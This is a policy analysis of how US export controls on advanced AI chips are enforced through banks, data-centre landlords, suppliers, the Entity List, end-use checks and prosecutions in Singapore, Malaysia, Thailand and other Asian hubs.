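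In Singapore, Citigroup, Standard Chartered and the three large local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, have begun asking data-centre clients to name the final users of their AI chips and show that they comply with the new US controls, according to *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the banks, has asked them to stay vigilant. OCBC said it had found no major compliance problem and that most of its data-centre business serves large American cloud companies.

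A loan contract can also give US export controls some force in a hub whose own laws don't include them. Citigroup and JPMorgan have proposed terms for a loan to Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the US investment firm Bain Capital, that would make Bridge responsible for following US export controls and the Entity List. A breach could let the banks declare a default, according to Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, citing Bloomberg. If Bridge signs the loan agreement, a Singapore court can enforce it, even though the court cannot punish Bridge for breaking a US rule.

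About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg in mid-November that they had not changed their terms, but a week later Singapore banks were asking about end users. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, says lenders may now want to see a US licence before a borrower can draw money for chips, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

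The banks lose fairly little by being cautious. *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing* (Tan Nai Lun, 2026) cites a CreditSights estimate that data centres make up about 3% to 5% of lending at DBS, OCBC and UOB. A developer with one half-built data centre has much more at stake in the same loan.

### Server makers' local sales offices

A manufacturer's sales office receives the order and the buyer's statement about the end user. It may also know where its engineers installed the machines and whether anyone has asked for repairs. In the Aperia case, prosecutors say the Singapore branch of a Dell company received the allegedly false statements, so its records are important evidence.

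Most of the duty of the seller's local office to check customers comes from US law and company policy. No hub is known to license the sale of AI servers as a business, so local agencies have no obvious license to revoke. The office's staff can still be guilty of a local crime if they help a buyer deceive the seller's compliance department, and the office may need an export permit for goods it ships from the hub.

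Nvidia has more influence over buyers than most regulators do, because buyers want its next chip. Teoh reports that Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information and tells them to limit their Chinese business to 49%. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) says that Nvidia gave this guidance verbally and applied it to new contracts, but that it is unclear whether the limit is mandatory.

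It is also unclear what the 49% measures. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a share of services, while *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to revenue. A later report describes a share of the chips rented out. These measures can give different results, since a cloud company that rents 60% of its chips to Chinese customers at a discount might still earn less than half its revenue from them.

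By late November, some companies selling Nvidia chips had gone further and refused to supply anyone who would rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). (Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power.) Such limits restrict lawful cloud companies with openly Chinese customers, but they do much less against a shell company, which would report that it has no Chinese customers.

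Suppliers can also review past sales. Nvidia is re-examining some Taiwan shipments of controlled products, according to a news summary published beside Fang (2026), in *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心 花旗與大華銀行嚴審放貸*.

### Data-centre landlords

A landlord can tell whether servers arrived, whether they are running and when a tenant takes them away. Fifty servers with eight advanced chips each draw very roughly half a megawatt, so their removal would show up on the electricity meter. The landlord usually cannot tell who is using the servers over the internet, because only the tenant has the customer list.

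Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, but the government can still influence operators through approvals and advice, as it did when BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) reports that on 24 November the trade ministry said its investment agency would advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve these companies. This advice was milder than the "order" that The News International described a week later. Only 55 of the 117 approved data-centre projects were operating, so for many recipients the advice concerned future tenants.

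One large landlord, the Singapore-based operator DayOne, acted at once. It began telling lenders on 24 November that it was ending its contract with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). At the price in Speedmatrix's other known agreement, US$897 million for 96 megawatts over seven years, the DayOne lease would bring in about US$24 million a year. DayOne had been considering a US stock-market listing, and it seems to have decided that its lenders and its access to American investors were worth more than that income.

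Dina reports that Bridge told lenders in February 2026, nine months before the US listing, that it had replaced Megaspeed, a customer at one of its Malaysian data centres, with another cloud company.

A landlord that rents out space in good faith commits no crime when a tenant diverts servers. It would risk prosecution if it knew the tenant had obtained the servers by fraud and helped to move or hide them, or if it lied to investigators about what had left. Purush points out that a landlord that ends a lease could lose a major customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest.

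### Who supervises them

The main supervisors are easy to identify, but there is little evidence on how closely those outside Singapore and Malaysia look at AI servers. None of the six hubs is known to have a specialist regulator for server makers' sales offices.

| Jurisdiction | Forwarders and brokers | Free-zone operators | Banks | Data-centre landlords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore Customs | Singapore Customs, by licence | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Unconfirmed for AI servers |
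| Malaysia | Royal Malaysian Customs Department; trade ministry for chip permits | Unconfirmed; customs can enter the zones | Bank Negara Malaysia | Trade ministry and its investment agency, through approvals and advice |
| Hong Kong | Customs and Excise Department | No separate zones needed | Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Unconfirmed |
| Taiwan | Customs Administration | Unconfirmed | Financial Supervisory Commission | Unconfirmed |
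| Thailand | Customs Department | Unconfirmed | Bank of Thailand | Unconfirmed |
| UAE | Federal and emirate customs authorities | Unconfirmed; zone authorities often run the zones themselves | Central bank; separate regulators in the financial free zones | Unconfirmed |

### Malaysia in November 2026

Malaysia's data-centre industry felt commercial pressure before either government had acted against Megaspeed. On 10 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request. The ministry later stressed it had not cleared the company.

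Investors sold shares in YTL Power, which holds the data-centre business of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, without waiting for an investigation. The company lost RM5.5 billion, about an eighth of its market value, between 10 and 13 November, as investors tried to work out how much of YTL's business depended on Megaspeed. YTL is one of Nvidia's cloud partners. According to Tan Ai Leng, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. No authority is reported to have accused YTL of wrongdoing.

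Bankers told Teoh that week that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. One executive at a local investment bank said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". The bankers gave no list of deals or total value, so "about half" is best read as an informed impression.

The US rule that took effect on 19 November gave lenders a more concrete reason to hesitate. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth US$7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. None had reportedly collapsed. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) describes what appear to be the same four:

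- US$6.6 billion for Bridge, where the banks postponed their checks;
- US$480 million for Aolani, a Singapore neocloud, which faced more questions;
- US$372 million for Digital Halo, which lost a bank;
- US$300 million for a data centre in Thailand, which lost a private credit fund.

About 85% of the total comes from one borrower, Bridge, which had done business with Megaspeed. Bridge's US$6.6 billion is the most its loan could grow to.

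Fear of US enforcement was probably the main cause of the freeze, but not the only one, and some of the stalled projects might have struggled without it. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. Lending had also been unusually heavy. AsiaOne reports that borrowers in Asia-Pacific raised US$36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025.

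### Does the pressure reach the right companies?

Data-centre developers can reasonably object that a financing freeze punishes lawful businesses. Until November 2026, a Malaysian operator could usually buy advanced chips without a US licence, and many openly rented computing power to Chinese customers. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian project as saying that up to half of the future capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". A Johor property consultant was less pessimistic, saying that investors had become choosier and that a project might struggle to find funding if it relied mainly on Chinese demand or could not show how it would meet the American requirements.

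The freeze is also poorly suited to stopping shells. A shell that buys servers with its hidden customer's money does not need a construction loan, and a diverter can ship the machines without building a data centre. Even Megaspeed, a much larger business, had recorded a deposit of US$1.52 billion from a customer. The bank processing such a payment is better placed to ask questions than lenders reviewing another company's data centre.

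Developers also warn that pressure on one hub will send business to another with less scrutiny. This warning is less convincing for cloud rental than for physical smuggling. The new US licence requirement for buying chips covers only five countries, but a data centre anywhere needs a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). Faisal gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. Outside Southeast Asia, lenders are asking whether a planned South Korean site for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu needs a licence.

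Physical chips can move more easily. Stan reports that sellers have offered thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres are seeking American customers, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. There is no evidence that diverters bought any of the chips, but a shell company would look for a sudden surplus held by companies short of cash. Pressure on lawful cloud companies could therefore make diversion easier for a while.

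The best argument for pressing these businesses is that few others see the goods. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argues that Singapore should replace "assumed trust" with "verified trust" and have chip companies and logistics firms help design the checks, because they know how the supply chain works. The argument is strong for imposing duties on forwarders, cargo handlers and landlords, which can notice when particular servers move, but weaker for cutting off loans to a whole class of borrowers, since a lender normally sees only documents.

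Malaysia could require landlords to tell the trade ministry when a tenant removes advanced AI servers. The ministry could then check for an export permit or ask where the servers had gone. The notice would give it early warning of transfers between companies inside Malaysia, which the export permit does not cover. Landlords would not have to identify every cloud customer, and the requirement would pose little risk to honest tenants. It would still miss servers that go straight from the airport to a warehouse and out again. In those cases, the forwarder and the cargo handler may be the only outsiders who know about the shipment.

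## What the United States can do without the hub's courts

American measures against diversion are strongest before a shipment leaves and much weaker afterwards. The US government does not have to ask any Malaysian official before stopping an American manufacturer from selling servers to a company in Malaysia, but it cannot make that company return servers it already has.

### A claim that follows the chip

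Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of any item subject to US jurisdiction. Because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, US jurisdiction over them usually depends on the foreign direct product rule.

The foreign direct product rule covers a chip made abroad if the chip is powerful enough to meet the US control entries and is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It also covers a chip from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. The leading chip factories all depend on American design software or machinery, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026 while repealing most of the licensing scheme of January 2025.

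Suppose a factory in Taiwan ships a server to a Malaysian company, which sells it to a second Malaysian company, which sends it to China. The United States claims legal control over all three steps, although the server has never been on US soil.

Under international law, a state can often regulate conduct abroad if it has a strong enough link to that conduct. But it cannot use force or make arrests on another state's territory without permission, a principle the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927. A US agent who finds the server in a Kuala Lumpur warehouse has no power to open the crate, and an American arrest warrant does not authorise a Malaysian officer to detain anyone. Legal authority over a shipment also doesn't give the United States information about it, since no US export filing records a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia.

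The claim still matters a great deal, because the companies that sell these machines are mostly American or have large American businesses. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), Fortune reports that BIS announced nearly US$420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the year to May 2026. Three-fifths of that was a US$252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-factory equipment, for shipping US$126 million of machinery to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which is normally the legal maximum for a large transaction. BIS could collect it without a Korean court because Applied Materials has its headquarters and much of its property in California, whereas a shell company in a hub could ignore such a penalty.

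### The licence rule of November 2026

The most important recent change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a US licence, with a 30-day exemption for some shipments already on their way. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

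Previously, an American company selling to an ordinary Singaporean buyer did not have to apply for a licence. It must now tell BIS who the parties are before the goods move, and BIS can refuse the licence, attach conditions or ask to visit the buyer. The company in the earlier example, which was incorporated in February and ordered US$40 million of servers in June, would have to satisfy a government reviewer as well as a salesperson who wants to make the sale. BIS would still rely largely on what the applicant said, so a front company with a convincing data-centre plan might get a licence.

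The requirement also applies to transfers within each of the five countries. Malaysia's own permit does not cover a sale between two companies inside Malaysia, so on paper the US rule fills that gap. But two companies with no American business risk little by breaking the rule, and BIS may never learn of the sale.

#### The exclusion for American companies

A seller needs no licence in the five countries if it meets certain reporting requirements and the receiver, or the receiver's ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. This exemption covers the large American cloud companies, which are building data centres across Southeast Asia. It also makes sense for enforcement, because US agencies can search a parent company based in the United States, fine it and prosecute its managers.

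The exclusion seems to rely too heavily on an American address as evidence of honesty, though. In a Florida case described below, prosecutors allege that the front company was in Tampa. The exclusion will work well only if sellers check that the parent is a real business as well as where it is registered.

#### Why these five?

BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The reasons are clear for three of them. Malaysia has had two large seizures at an airport, Singapore is prosecuting 11 people and companies, and the buyer in the largest alleged diversion was in Bangkok. There is much less published evidence on Indonesia and Brazil, and Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) treats the choice of countries as an open question.

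Known smuggling routes only partly explain the list. C4ADS traced shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but only Malaysia is among the five. Vietnam did not need to be added because the United States already required licences for it. India was not already covered, and a shell company there can still order advanced chips without a location-based licence. Officials most likely wanted to cover countries with growing data-centre industries and no existing licence requirement, and gave priority to those with known smuggling cases.

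Who wrote the rule may also have affected the choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Those offices deal with trade and foreign policy more broadly than BIS's enforcement staff do, so the risk of diversion may not have been the only consideration.

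A fixed list of countries will go out of date if diverters can form a new company elsewhere within days, so one answer is the power to add countries quickly. Another is to threaten governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the US export-control system. It has not said how much enforcement a country must do to avoid these measures. The threat gives Singapore and Malaysia a reason to publicise their raids and seizures, and perhaps to carry out more of them.

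#### The United Arab Emirates, Taiwan and Hong Kong

The other three hubs each fall under different rules. The November rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries. The United Arab Emirates is in one of these groups, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile proliferation. The exclusion for American companies covers only the five newly added countries, so an American cloud company appears to need a licence for its data centre in Dubai but not for one in Johor.

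Hong Kong counts as part of China. Taiwan has no licence requirement based on destination, probably because chips and servers constantly pass through its factories and requiring a licence for each movement would disrupt production. Taiwan is therefore the only one of the six hubs where a locally owned company can generally still receive advanced chips without a US licence.

| Jurisdiction | US licence for advanced chips sent there? | Reason |
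|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes, since 19 November 2026, unless the receiver is US-headquartered | Risk of diversion |
| Malaysia | The same | Risk of diversion |
| Thailand | The same | Risk of diversion |
| Hong Kong | Yes | Treated as part of China |
| Taiwan | Not because of the destination | A Chinese parent or a prohibited end use would still trigger one |
| UAE | Yes | Missile-proliferation country group |

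#### Renting computing power

The rule's other main part concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Until November 2026, BIS treated such rentals as largely outside its control. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

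Wherever the data centre is, a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will help provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau. Malaysia's permit rules use the same unit. Fifty servers with eight H100 chips each come to about 6.3 million units, roughly half the threshold. The same number of servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which score more than twice as high, would exceed it. Separate sites count together if the operator runs them as one system.

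The control also applies if a data centre's use changes later. An operator in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers and then takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

That penalty shows the limits of American power. The United States cannot switch off a data centre in Johor, but it can block the operator from buying the next generation of chips. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new hardware every few years, but it would do little to deter a company that never planned to buy again.

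An exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, may be hard to enforce. The same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, and an on-site inspector usually cannot tell which they are doing. BIS will have to rely on the operator's account of how its customers use the chips. Singapore's weapons test similarly depends on knowing the end use.

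BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its existing rules. Operators that rented to Chinese customers before November will want to call it a change, and they have a good argument based on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. If the control is read retroactively, cloud companies that acted lawfully could face penalties, and they would have a reason to withhold old customer records from investigators.

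### The Entity List

Country-wide licence rules treat honest and dishonest buyers alike, but the Entity List lets BIS single out one company. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), a listing requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide by vote. They can add a party by majority, without advance notice or a hearing, but must be unanimous to remove one.

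On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, adding Megaspeed and six other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) lists them as they appear in the rule:

- **Malaysia:** MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix.
- **Singapore:** Apex Enterprise Solutions, Megaspeed International and Swiftdata.
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand).

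BIS relied on the risk part of the test and did not say that any of the seven had diverted a chip. The lower standard let it act without publishing its evidence or waiting for a trial, but it also means the listing is poor evidence that a diversion took place. Alibaba, which owns Apex, says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its reputation.

A US licence is now required for any transaction in which one of the seven is the purchaser, an intermediate or ultimate consignee, or the end user. The requirement covers every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary spare parts and much software as well as AI chips. BIS will presume that it should refuse any licence application. The listing does not freeze a company's bank accounts, as US financial sanctions can, or require it to return items it has already received.

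This is a severe penalty for a working cloud company. Landlords and lenders began leaving Megaspeed within days, even though no court had found against it. The penalty would have little effect on a shell that has already forwarded its only shipment, since the shell was not going to order anything else.

Suppliers can act much earlier than BIS. The Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, seventeen months before the official listing. Speedmatrix's records nevertheless show an order for US$804 million of Blackwell modules the following month. It isn't known whether that order went through. Unlike a refusal by Nvidia, the Entity List binds every server maker and reseller.

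#### A disagreement over an address

The two governments disagree on how many of the companies are Malaysian. BIS put three under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry recognises only Speedmatrix and MSFusion, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The disputed company is presumably PT Megaspeed International. "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company, and Faisal says the seven are spread across four countries, including Indonesia. An Indonesian company with a Malaysian address would explain the difference.

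Sellers screen customers by name and address. The Malaysian registrar cannot fine or strike off a company registered in another country, but Malaysian officials can still inspect any servers the company keeps in Malaysia.

#### What happens if the owner starts again

Suppose the owner of a listed company forms a new company the day after the listing, with a different name, address and director. The listing still legally covers a sale to the new company if the listed company is the real end user. But a supplier that searches the list for the new company will find no match, and the listed company has a strong incentive to keep its own name off the paperwork.

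In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to address part of this problem with its affiliates rule. The rule extended the restrictions on a listed company to any business at least 50% owned by listed parties, even if BIS had not named it. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing, so the rule's future may depend more on those negotiations than on its usefulness against diversion.

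While the suspension lasts, a separately incorporated subsidiary is not covered on the basis of ownership alone, although a careful seller should treat the connection as a warning sign. Megaspeed once reported seven subsidiaries, but the November rule names only five companies besides Megaspeed and Alibaba's Apex. At least two of those subsidiaries are therefore missing from the rule, unless they have closed, merged or changed hands.

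The affiliates rule would cover those subsidiaries if it came back into force. It would do little against the replacement company in the example, because the same businessman, or his cousin, could own the shares directly. The businessman is not on the list, so his ownership would not trigger the 50% test. BIS could list him by name, but he could then hold the shares through a nominee.

The country-based licence requirement does more than the Entity List to hinder an owner who replaces a listed shell company with a new one. A replacement company in Malaysia needs a licence for advanced chips regardless of its name or owner. If the owner moves to India or Taiwan instead, the supplier has to discover the link to the listed company itself, and the listing helps mainly by giving the supplier a name, an address and perhaps a director to compare.

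### End-use checks

An end-use check is a visit by US officials, either before BIS issues a licence, to find out whether the buyer is a real business, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where the papers say they are. Officers posted at American embassies make many of these visits, and others travel from the United States.

U.S. Commerce Department agents have no power to enter a building abroad. They need the company's permission and the consent of the host government, because an official investigation without that government's consent would infringe its sovereignty. Local police can help, as Singapore's did when Commerce agents checked Megaspeed in June 2025, but they act under their own law and for their own reasons.

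If a visit is refused or keeps being postponed, the United States again responds by restricting future supply. eCFR's *Control Policy* provides for an Unverified List of companies whose honesty BIS could not confirm. A company on the list can no longer receive items under licence exceptions, and must sign a statement about its intentions before it can receive items that need no licence. Since October 2022, BIS has also been able to put a company on the Entity List when its host government persistently prevents a check. This penalises the company for a decision it may not have made, and so puts pressure on the government through its own businesses.

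Even a successful visit proves only that the servers were there when officers counted them. Officers cannot see who is using the machines over the internet. Surprise would help, but a surprise visit is difficult to arrange when it needs another government's permission.

The people being inspected may also have prepared for the visit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used decoy machines to fool inspectors (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Inspectors can also miss chips because of honest confusion. Nvidia's own audit of Megaspeed at first missed chips that the company later said were in other warehouses.

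BIS is also short of people for this work. Gerut reports that the administration asked for US$450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 budget year, which would double the bureau's workforce, and that earlier funding paid for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. More officers would allow more visits, but each visit would still need consent. A technical check might not need consent, and the Chip Security Act, a bill pending in Congress in May 2026, would require chips to have some means of confirming their location. If that worked reliably, BIS could learn without sending anyone to Malaysia that a server had left the country, though it would still need Malaysia's help to recover the server.

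### Whom American prosecutors can reach

US prosecutors have brought a series of criminal cases over AI chips since 2025. Most of the defendants known to be in custody or on bail were arrested in the United States or surrendered there. The accounts that follow are allegations, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

#### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, the authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, over the alleged US$2.5 billion diversion, and he pleaded not guilty. In October, a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to charges including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

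Sun's plea settles only his own guilt, but it could give prosecutors a witness who knows how the buyer in Southeast Asia operated. They have time to prepare such a witness for Liaw's trial. Patel reports that the court moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence.

Thailand's authorities are best placed to question the company that received the servers, since it is in Bangkok. There is very little public evidence of what the authorities have done.

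#### Operation Gatekeeper

Most of the chips in Operation Gatekeeper started in American warehouses. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least US$160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Hsu and the company received more than US$50 million in transfers that originated in China.

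Agents arrested Benlin Yuan in Virginia in November 2025 and Fanyue Gong in New York five days later. Both businessmen are accused of conspiring with employees of Hong Kong logistics and Chinese AI companies. In Gong's case, prosecutors allege that straw buyers told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers then allegedly relabelled the chips as ordinary computer parts for export. Both men were in custody in December 2025, while Hsu was on bond awaiting sentencing and faced up to ten years in prison.

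US authorities seized more than US$50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if all of that had been chips, it would be only about a third of the US$160 million in Hsu's case. They could seize it because it was still within their reach, but for chips that had already arrived in Hong Kong or the mainland, they could only prosecute the people who had sent them. The Justice Department announced no arrests in Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong authorities are not known to have taken any public action against the logistics company.

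#### The Florida case

Prosecutors in Florida allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li set up a fake property company in Tampa to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, Gerut reports. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and the other 50 H200 chips. The government is seeking to keep the 50 chips.

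The consignees in the two hubs were only part of the alleged deception, which began with an American company that may have looked like a domestic customer. Malaysia's chip permit requirement took effect six months after the last shipment through the country, so it could not have applied to any of them. There is no good public evidence that either hub prosecuted a company that handled the chips.

#### A supplier that refused

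In another case, Tommy Shad English, a businessman from Atlanta, allegedly placed a US$170 million order in October 2023 for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed an export licence for China. Prosecutors say that he and two alleged co-conspirators, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, used false buyers in Thailand. The order failed because of a company's compliance checks, as did a later one for 500 servers.

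This is encouraging evidence that suppliers can stop a large diversion without help from Thailand or any court. It is weak evidence of how often they do, because a false buyer that passes the checks may never be discovered. The authorities arrested Zheng in March 2026 and held him without bail, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later.

#### The Megaspeed indictment

Two weeks after the Entity List rule, prosecutors went further than BIS had. In an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, they accused an executive in China's electronics industry of conspiring with others on Megaspeed's behalf to send Nvidia servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), which federal prosecutors in Manhattan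 issued the same morning, appears to concern the same case.

BIS had spoken only of risk in the Megaspeed case, but prosecutors now allege in the indictment that a diversion took place, and they will have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Megaspeed has maintained that its business is lawful. A conviction would strengthen the case that a company with real revenue and data centres can also divert chips, but it would not show that most of Megaspeed's machines went to China.

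#### What the cases have in common

| Case | Alleged route | Size | Defendants | Outcome so far | Known action in the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | United States to a company in Bangkok, then China | US$2.5 billion of servers sold to the company | Liaw arrested; Sun before a US court | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges and awaits trial | Unconfirmed |
| Operation Gatekeeper | US warehouses to Hong Kong and mainland China | At least US$160 million in chips, including attempts | Yuan and Gong in custody and Hsu on bond in December 2025 | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; later outcomes unconfirmed | None known |
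| Florida | A Tampa company to Thailand and Malaysia, then China | 400 chips, plus two failed attempts | Custody unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | False buyers in Thailand, for customers in China | US$170 million in the first order, which failed | Zheng held; Kelly and English surrendered | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Megaspeed | Servers diverted to China; hub unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Three people charged, if the two announcements concern the same case | Charges announced in December 2026 | Singapore investigating; Malaysia told data centres to avoid the company |

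Every arrest whose location is known took place in the United States. Yuan and Gong came from China, but they lived or worked close enough for American agents to find them. Most of the receiving companies' directors, the Hong Kong logistics company's staff and the eventual customers are not among those in custody.

Whether someone stands trial seems to depend at least as much on where they are as on how important their role was. The charges describe participants in Hong Kong and mainland China who are not known to have been arrested. The pattern may partly reflect where the ringleaders were, since American prosecutors naturally take cases with an American conspirator and some of these schemes may well have been organised from Texas or New York.

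Prosecuting the American side is still worth doing. A diverter who wants thousands of new servers usually needs a seller, broker or executive who answers to US law, and the threat of prison deters such people more than a listing deters a shell's owners. But David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years. By then the servers are old and the shell has probably gone. A director who lives in Kuala Lumpur and never travels can ignore an indictment in Manhattan unless Malaysia agrees to extradite him.

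## Evidence, suspects and extradition: where cooperation fails

Extraditing that director would be the last step in a case that depends on foreign help from the start. Singapore's police may need a manufacturer's emails from California and customs records from Malaysia before they can charge anyone over a diverted server. American prosecutors often need similar records from Singapore. Officials use the word "cooperation" for forms of help as different as a phone call between detectives, a court order for bank records and the surrender of a suspect.

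### Phone calls, court orders and surrender

Informal police contact is the quickest way to get help from abroad. A detective can call a foreign counterpart, go through an embassy liaison officer or send a message through Interpol. None of this needs a treaty, and an answer may come within days. But foreign police can share only what they already hold or what someone gives them voluntarily, and a court may not accept it as evidence. Each country also decides what legal force to give an Interpol red notice, which asks police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a person.

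Mutual legal assistance is formal help between states in gathering evidence for criminal cases. Singapore's Attorney-General and the US Justice Department handle these requests for their countries. If the receiving country accepts a request, its courts can take a witness's testimony, freeze property or order a bank to produce records. The evidence comes in a form that a trial court can use, but it often takes many months to arrive.

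Extradition transfers a person from one state to another to face trial or punishment. Hong Kong, which is not a state, calls it surrender. The requesting state normally needs a charge or an arrest warrant, so it cannot use extradition just to question someone. A judge in the other state checks the request against the treaty and local law, and a minister usually makes the final decision.

In the example of the fifty servers, Singapore's police could learn by phone that the Malaysian buyer's warehouse is empty. But prosecutors would probably need mutual legal assistance to use the buyer's bank records at trial, and extradition to try a director who stayed in Malaysia.

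### Treaties with the United States

| Jurisdiction | Extradition | Mutual legal assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1931 treaty between the United States and Britain, which Singapore inherited; in force | No general treaty; a 2000 agreement covers drug cases, and a Singapore statute covers the rest |
| Malaysia | Treaty of 1995; in force since 1997 | Treaty of 2006; in force since 2009 |
| Thailand | Treaty of 1983; in force since 1991 | Treaty of 1986; in force since 1993 |
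| Hong Kong | Agreement of 1996; suspended since August 2020 | Agreement of 1997; suspended since August 2020 |
| Taiwan | None | Agreement of 2002 between the two sides' unofficial missions; in force |
| UAE | None | Treaty signed in 2022; entry into force unconfirmed |

Only Malaysia and Thailand have working treaties of both kinds. Singapore has no general treaty on evidence, but its Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act 2000 still lets it help a country that promises similar help in return. Singapore and the United States have also joined the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime, which requires members to assist one another in serious cases involving organised groups.

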